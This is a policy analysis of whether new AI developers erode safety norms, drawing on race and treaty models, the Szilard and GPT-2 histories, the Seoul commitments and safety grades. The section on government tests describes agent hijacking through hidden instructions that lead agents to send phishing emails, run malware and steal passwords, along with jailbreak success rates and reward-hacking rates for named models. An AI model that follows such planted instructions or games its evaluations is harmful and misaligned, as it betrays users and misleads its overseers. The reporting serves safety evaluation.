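| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
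|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams raise the danger in most of these cases. They lower it when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams always increase the danger when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, but in that case extra teams make no difference while n is below μ/e.

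The model assumes that each extra team is as likely as any other to be the best, and of its assumptions this one fits newcomers worst. Real entrants have less compute and usually start months behind. When capabilities are public, a team that enters in third place or lower changes nothing in the model, so a company like Arcee would have no effect on the leaders' safety. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which leaves out the danger from a system that arrives second.

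Later models reach similar conclusions in other ways. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI, and that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that companies each race harder when there are more of them, because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. This result holds only if the industry's total danger at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

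*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This resembles the case in which weaker teams are more careless, and it suggests that newcomers are especially tempted to cut corners. But participants also responded to what their opponent had just done, which teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot do because they choose only once.

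### When one developer can decide for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia to show how a group can do something that nearly all its members think unwise. Many people in Australia could have introduced the rabbits. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and the animals went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

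Bostrom and colleagues assume N people who all want the best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful and each person has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as in the debate over Bergal's scenario. With p at 5%, that is 23% for five developers and 92% for fifty. In an example Bostrom and colleagues give, the harm is as large as the typical error, so p is about 16%, and with four people there is about an even chance that at least one acts. The same formula applies to norms that fail if a single developer refuses to follow them. If a pause requires all fifty developers to take part and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause has an 8% chance of holding.

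These figures require everyone's errors to be independent. AI developers draw on the same research and staff, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If fifty developers fell into five groups whose members always agreed, the chance would be 23% again. If all fifty shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 92% ≈ 49%

and with perfect agreement it would be 5% however many developers there were. So fifty like-minded developers could be safer than five very different ones.

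However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which firms with more similar technologies are more likely to deploy too early in order to be first. Competition can also have the opposite effect in this model, with firms holding back to learn from a rival's experience.

Fewer developers can take an expensive action. Suppose that a harmful system takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At least six developers have trained models that large, and if each has a 5% chance of building the system, the chance that at least one does is 26%. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold within a year, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Arcee, Magic and Reflection AI, which have all trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, could build it too. With eleven developers, the chance is 43%. A high compute requirement therefore gives defenders time by delaying the problem, but doesn't remove it.

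The developers who can afford the compute may be less likely than others to show restraint. In discussing who should vote on whether to take an action, Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think it a bad idea often never acquire the ability to do it, so those who can do it are more enthusiastic than average. If each of the six companies that bought the chips independently has a 10% chance of acting, rather than 5%, the chance that at least one acts is 47% instead of 26%.

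If the developers know about the curse, they can allow for it. In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when their estimate of the action's value exceeds the typical error, rather than zero. A majority vote works even better. If each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the action, a majority would wrongly approve it only about 0.1% of the time. But the vote helps only if all five accept the result, including those who lost.

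Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own advice: much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Their assumption of good intentions is a harder problem for AI. A company that releases a model early keeps the revenue while everyone bears the harm, so it may release the model even if it judges the risks correctly.

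### A treaty that countries can stay out of

In Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, self-interest is the whole problem. Each of N countries either cooperates or defects, and everyone benefits from each country that cooperates. If z countries cooperate in total, the payoffs are

payoff from defecting = b × z

payoff from cooperating = −c + d × z

where c is the cost of cooperating, and d and b are the benefits that each cooperator brings to other cooperators and to defectors. Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, so no country cooperates for its own sake, and that d is at least as large as b. If we replace the countries with AI developers, cooperating could mean holding back a new model until outside testers have finished with it.

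In one of his examples, there are five players, b and d are both 3, and c is 4. If all five cooperate, each gets 11. But only two sign the treaty, for reasons that Barrett works out by looking at each possible number of members:

- A single member would get −1 by cooperating, so it defects and everyone gets 0.
- Two members get 2 each. If one leaves, the other stops cooperating too and both get 0, so neither leaves.
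- A third player gets 6 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it stays out.

Members can deter a departure only by threatening to stop cooperating themselves. That threat is credible only if the treaty isn't worth keeping without the departing member. The number of members is therefore the smallest number that can gain by cooperating, which is the smallest whole number above c/d.

Under that rule, the number of players that sign a treaty does not depend on N, the total number of players. With the same payoffs, two players sign whether there are five or fifty, so the share that cooperates falls from 40% to 4% as more players enter.

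Larger gains from cooperation do reduce the number of signatories. The following values are for ten players, with b and d both equal to 1:

| Cost of cooperating | Members | Total gain if all ten cooperate | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 45 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |

When cooperation is barely worthwhile, a single departure ends it, so everyone has to stay. Two members will continue whatever the others do if cooperation is very worthwhile, so the rest can safely stop cooperating and rely on those two. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already used two related models to argue that such agreements can do little when they are most needed.

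One might expect repeated dealings to help, since anyone who cheats today can be made to suffer tomorrow. A permanent end to cooperation would deter cheating if the others meant it, but after a breach they would all do better by making up. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the others would actually want to carry out. Full cooperation then requires

N ≤ (b + c) / d

which in the example above is again two players. He also finds that honesty doesn't solve the problem. Even if every signatory always keeps its promises, players can still decline to make any. Companies that keep all their safety commitments may have committed themselves to very little.

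In the five-player example, joining always leaves a player c − d, or 1, worse off than staying out, so a trade penalty above 1 for outsiders would bring everybody in. This assumes that imposing the penalty doesn't hurt the members, but most trade restrictions hurt both sides. Barrett credits such restrictions with much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and notes that the Kyoto climate agreement had none. He adds that industrial countries would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if no one else did, which made the remaining problem much easier.

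Members could also pay outsiders to join. Three outsiders would each need slightly more than 1, and their cooperation would raise each founding member's payoff from 2 to 11 before the payments, so the founders would gain far more than they paid. The Montreal Protocol used side payments to bring in poorer countries. But every player would rather receive such a payment than make one.

Barrett's model assumes identical players, but AI developers differ greatly. He also limits his theory to countries, because courts can enforce legal contracts between companies. Where competition law forbids such contracts, companies may not be able to negotiate openly at all. The model is therefore a better guide to agreements between governments, or between companies in different countries, than to a contract between two American companies.

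### Pausing while a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries with unequal AI capabilities. F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates machine learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. While the follower is behind, its capability grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

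The first three factors describe the follower's own research. Its starting speed is a_B. The factor e^(γt) represents the effect of its growing supply of compute. This factor doubles every year because compute quadruples in that time, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) represents how much AI systems help with research, and it rises tenfold between 0 and 1 on the scale.

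The last term is diffusion, the progress the follower makes by copying the leader's work. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap between them, about 11% in Gan's calibration. Diffusion stops when the follower catches up.

If the leader stops completely and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, the follower needs

T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

months to close a gap of G. Suppose that the gap is 100 points, own research adds 3 points a month, and diffusion closes 12% of the gap each month. The follower starts at 15 points a month, so it appears to be less than seven months behind. But when the gap is down to 50 points, it gains only 9 a month, and near the end barely more than 3. It takes 13.4 months to catch up, twice the apparent lead. A follower that gained all 15 points through its own research would catch up in 6.7 months.

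A leader can therefore pause alone for longer if its rivals depend mostly on copying. Gan's main example has a follower six months behind that catches up in 12 months, with 81% of its initial progress coming from diffusion. Other mixtures shorten the possible pause:

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start of a pause | After both sides have paused for 24 months |
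|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

Gan took the 12-month assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He derived the 81% from that assumption, so the model is not evidence that a real leader could pause for a year. Followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu still do much of their own research, so a pause of six to nine months is more plausible than 12, even for a leader with a six-month lead.

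The leader can slow down instead of stopping completely. The follower never overtakes it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader could keep up that pace using less than 1% of its compute for capability research, instead of the usual 50%. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to react to a surprise.

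The last column of the table concerns an agreement in which both sides pause. Their capabilities don't change, but their compute keeps growing, so a side that secretly resumed development would make faster progress each month. Gan works out how much monitoring would prevent this. In his example, each side gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race openly. If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m per month, and the other side has w months to respond, they catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops paying when

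m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

so half the time to respond requires twice the monitoring. At the monitoring cost that Gan assumes, neither side would pay for the agreement once w fell below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months of pausing. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months. Between rivals with equal compute, one of them six months behind, the agreement could not begin at the original cost. Gan says that no evidence guided his choice of what each side gains, so the dates show only that agreements get harder to sustain as compute grows.

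The follower in this model also behaves the same way whatever the leader does. A real follower might use the pause to recruit the leader's staff and customers, or might slow down too. With several followers, the fastest one determines how long the leader can wait, so a newcomer can only shorten the pause or leave it unchanged.

### Numbers, closeness and what developers can see

These models give different reasons for worrying about newcomers.

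| Model | Number of developers | How close they are | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to be first | More teams usually raise the danger | With public capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters | Knowing capabilities usually raises the danger |
| Unilateralist's curse | The chance of a mistake rises towards certainty | Irrelevant once a developer is able to act | Sharing information and judgements helps |
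| Treaty | The share that cooperates falls | Not modelled | Everyone sees who cooperates |
| Pause with a follower | Two only | Sets the length of the pause | Quick detection makes an agreement possible |

Two-player models do not directly describe a world with fifty developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two equal players, lists the restriction to two players among its limitations and suggests that private companies and smaller states may be players too.

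In the table, information is harmful in the race but helpful in the pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a way to resolve this apparent contradiction. In the model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a safety threshold rises steadily but more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. If either firm goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that ends their profits.

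The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can hold each other to the safe pace, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between those levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

Holding to the safe pace works because each firm can see the other's moves and respond to them. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, cheating becomes more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the other teams. AI companies revise their plans every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably more realistic, and more openness about internal capabilities should make cooperation easier.

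In *Racing to the Precipice*, a tie is the most dangerous situation, because a slight cut in safety wins the race. But in one version of Gan's racing model, every company publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead by going faster, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication is late and incomplete, so the spread of findings today brings rivals closer without removing the reward for being first.

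### Whether a few leaders are enough

If newcomers always arrive later, perhaps only the leaders need to cooperate. Three companies, each with a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, have a 14% chance of at least one mistake, compared with 92% for fifty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable system, so a follower adds no risk as long as it stays behind, however fast it moves. In climate research, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters instead of every member of the United Nations.

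The reply has some force for norms that delay the leaders only slightly. If outside tests delay each release by a month and the nearest newcomer is four to ten months behind, the leaders can wait for the results and still be ahead. The reply is weaker for a long pause, because newcomers can catch up once the leaders stop. Some newcomers also catch up quickly without a pause. An agreement among the leaders of 2022 would have missed xAI, which was within months of the frontier by 2025. A company in that position has Barrett's reason for staying out, since it benefits from the others' restraint without holding back itself.

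A more important difference from climate change is that a developer that reaches a dangerous capability a year late still has the same capability, whereas a small emitter does little damage however late it joins. The delay helps if the leaders have used the year to repair the weaknesses that such a system could exploit. Otherwise, they have only postponed the danger.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on whether the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. If it does, a 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the follower's system remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 94%. A 24-month pause agreed by both countries leaves a 7% chance in the first case and 79% in the second.

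These percentages, which Gan warns against reading as estimates, come from a scenario with grim assumptions. But the two cases differ so much that the leaders' restraint would achieve little unless something also made later systems safer. If the danger continues but the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, the chance of catastrophe after the leader's pause is 47% instead of 94%.

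## Whether newcomers have kept to safety norms

In most of these models, a safety norm gets harder to keep as more developers enter. But physicists failed to agree on one in 1939, even though only two laboratories had findings to keep secret.

### Szilard's request

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, there would be a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. The letter made little impression, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two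 days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality and first answered Szilard with "Nuts!", but he accepted the majority's wish and asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's allies cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

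Joliot's group refused a week later. The French believed in open science and expected nuclear power stations long before any bomb. They needed the credit for their discoveries to raise money for research. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, which only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia seemed to be proposing. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the same discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

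The French assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The number of rivals they imagined mattered more than the real number. The French were not newcomers, since Joliot and his wife, Irène Curie, had won a Nobel Prize in 1935. Szilard, by contrast, had no job or home.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists began censoring themselves in 1940, without government involvement. At Columbia, a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

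In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published an essential step towards making plutonium, because they had not noticed its connection with fission. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, to introduce a general system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee. The committee withheld sensitive papers from publication but showed them to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit. Berkeley researchers discovered plutonium that December, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021).

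By then the danger was much more obvious. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, because they handled nearly all important American physics papers. AI has no such bottleneck, since anyone can put a model's weights online. A company that withholds a model also loses revenue that it can't recover by releasing the model later.

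### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a milder form of restraint with GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages, including one with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

At least two outside projects had copied the full-size model by then. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his copy for around a week on a cluster of Google's chips, which *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes as more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He planned to publish the weights but changed his mind in June, after talking with OpenAI and others. He worried that the developer of a truly dangerous model might one day need others to respect its caution, though he didn't think GPT-2 was very dangerous. In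 *Addendum*, he had already reported that his copy performed significantly worse than the original, so he gave up less by withholding it than someone with a better model would have.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen trained a copy of GPT-2 at Brown University and published it in August. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues point out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to replicate. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they wanted to show that people outside elite laboratories could build such software, and argued that releasing it would help others prepare for future advances. They also noted that other people were replicating the model.

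Anyone who can release a model can make this last argument, and it becomes more persuasive as their number grows. One of the two known replicators did not release a model, but the other did, which was enough to end OpenAI's control, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Still, OpenAI's caution kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. The benefit of that delay is unclear, because when OpenAI released its own full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

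### Who signed the Seoul commitments

The companies made their most explicit joint promise in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a developer names the most serious risks, sets thresholds at which they would become intolerable, and explains what it will do as a model approaches them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

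The newcomers xAI, Mistral and Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Four more companies joined later, including Magic and MiniMax. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign.

Newcomers' records after signing vary widely. Magic published a policy in 2024, well before the deadline. The policy tied the company's duty to test for dangerous abilities to its models' scores on a coding benchmark. xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit and a full framework that August. As of June 2026, Z.ai and Mistral still had no full framework, according to the twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks.

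Some established companies also fell short. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories. IBM and Samsung had signed but were not on the list, although neither lacked money or staff.

A published framework may commit a company to very little. The institute's reviewers complain that nothing in xAI's framework links a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so the thresholds barely constrain the company. The fact that a company hasn't signed is also weak evidence that it does no testing. Companies that already intended to write a framework had the most reason to sign, so comparing signatories with other companies can't show how much the promise changed their conduct.

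The practice of publishing such frameworks also came from a newcomer. Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees and released its first well-known model in 2023. That September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or deploying more capable models. OpenAI published a similar document three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic is an unusual case, because its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, but it shows that new companies do not always weaken norms and can introduce them.

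### The grades

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, using an absolute scale and weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0.

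| Company | Position | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | leader | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | leader | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | leader | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | large established company | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | newcomer | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | large established company | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
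| xAI | newcomer | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | newcomer | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | newcomer | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The three leaders average 2.32 and the four newcomers 0.58. Meta and Alibaba, which are rich and long established, average 1.10. Alibaba scores no better than Z.ai, so age and money don't guarantee a good grade. The institute reported a clear divide between the top three and the other companies in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Since then the overall grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, but so has OpenAI's, while Meta's has risen.

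Rankings also differ by area. The current-harms grade mostly covers models' results on safety tests and how well their safeguards work, along with incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on that grade, although Meta has a much better framework. No company scored above a D+ in planning for the most extreme risks.

The grades depend partly on how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers more reasons to award marks. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organised. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from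 poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

The companies in the index were also chosen largely by their models' positions on a public leaderboard in April, which left out Moonshot, MiniMax, Reflection AI and Arcee. The graded newcomers are therefore among the most prominent, and the index contains no information about the safety practices of a company like Arcee.

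A second index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only disclosure. It gives companies up to 100 points for what they publish about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added harder indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so changes in company behaviour don't fully explain the fall. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in between. DeepSeek and Meta both scored low despite publishing their models' weights. IBM came first even though it was missing from METR's list of safety frameworks, so a company's reputation for responsibility can depend a lot on which document people consult.

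### What government tests found

Government evaluators have tested some newcomers' models directly, so they don't have to rely on what companies disclose. In September 2025 the US standards body CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The first safety test was for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American frontier models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

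The second test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American models CAISI tested included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so open release probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, though only a very large bias could produce a gap between 94% and 8%.

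The public record on Moonshot's models is patchier. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but its published results cover only the model's abilities and political censorship. In July 2026, a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks on software or carrying out offensive operations in a simulated network. K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's corporate network exercise in one attempt out of ten.

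Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did considerably better than R1-0528. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with jailbreaks. A newcomer can evidently improve a model's defences if it tries.

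However, GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten practical tasks in building attacks on a browser engine. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks. The two sets of results are compatible if the model mainly refuses requests that state an obviously malicious purpose, which an attacker can leave out.

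These tests give a minimum for the risk of open models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. They also measure finished models, so they are weak evidence of how carefully the developer worked. A company could test a model thoroughly, find that it is dangerous and release it anyway.

The leading developers' safeguards also fail. CAISI reports that in a public contest with more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts, attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

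More recent tests by the start-up Gray Swan suggest that who develops a model matters more than how long the developer has existed. The tests measured *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's best models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia did badly, but that xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, did even worse. Two other Google models were the most resistant to hidden instructions, following them in only 2.3% and 2.5% of cases within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

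### Chinese commitments and rules

Western assessors can underrate Chinese companies if they look only for the documents that American companies publish. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed a set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about risks. These promises resemble the Seoul commitments but don't require a company to set thresholds at which it would stop.

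Chinese developers also have legal duties that had no American equivalent when they took effect. Since August 2023 they have had to assess the security of most public chatbots and register them with the authorities before launch. A technical standard sets out how they should check a model's training text and its answers. Much of the checking concerns political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model can pass and still help someone attack a computer network. The tests on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest that this happens.

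The Future of Life Institute took these rules into account by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each area, and one of the seven reviewers works in Beijing. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect what the government requires, and described Z.ai's reliance on official guidance as "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. That criticism is reasonable for risks the rules don't cover. But a company that follows a binding rule may be more dependable than one that follows its own policy, which it can rewrite at any time.

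Some Chinese developers and researchers have gone beyond what the rules require. The institute credits Z.ai with safety research built into its products and with some arrangements for handling incidents. DeepSeek included safety tests in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper and rated the model's safety without a filter as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o. It reported a much better result with the filter it runs on its own service, but people who download the weights don't get that filter.

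Chinese work on extreme risks is also growing outside the companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports tests for deception and for agents whose behaviour gets worse as they gain experience. It found that reminding such agents to act safely gave only superficial protection. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not obliged to act on this kind of research just because it is published.

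### How rivals entered the leaders' own rules

Newcomers could also weaken safety norms by giving leaders a reason to relax their own rules. Two leaders already have policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions should make any use of the clause visible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

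Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The news site Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the best team's caution depends on its lead over the second-best.

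The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to stop unilaterally, and that some companies had made their restraint conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

Newcomers are not to blame for all of this. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and it would lack a significant lead over them even if DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI had never existed. Companies also have their own reasons to drop burdensome commitments, and they can use competitors as an excuse. Showing that the newcomers' entry caused the change would require internal records of which rivals the companies had in mind, and these are not public.

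A newcomer could still trigger OpenAI's clause. If Moonshot or Z.ai published the weights of a model that OpenAI would class as high-risk, people could remove any safeguards it had. OpenAI would then have to do very little to meet its requirement to stay more protective than the rival.

Leaders have also moved towards newcomers' practice on military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute. Here too, government demand is at least as plausible a cause as competition. Anthropic gave up one Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, so a leader can still refuse such terms when rivals are willing to take its place.

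### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached many conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would all have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. Nobody offered to go first, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause or end it.

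Such conditions let any capable developer block a pause, so each new entrant makes one less likely. The leaders may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but their conditions also mean they will probably never have to stop.

More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which argued that developers must deliberately pace AI development. A competing letter from more than 50 companies argued that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The competing letter seems to have been a response to official worries about Chinese open models. The two letters don't strictly contradict each other, but releasing more open models would make pacing harder, because each one shortens the lead that a developer could use for a pause. The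 employees who signed the first letter also can't commit their employers to anything.

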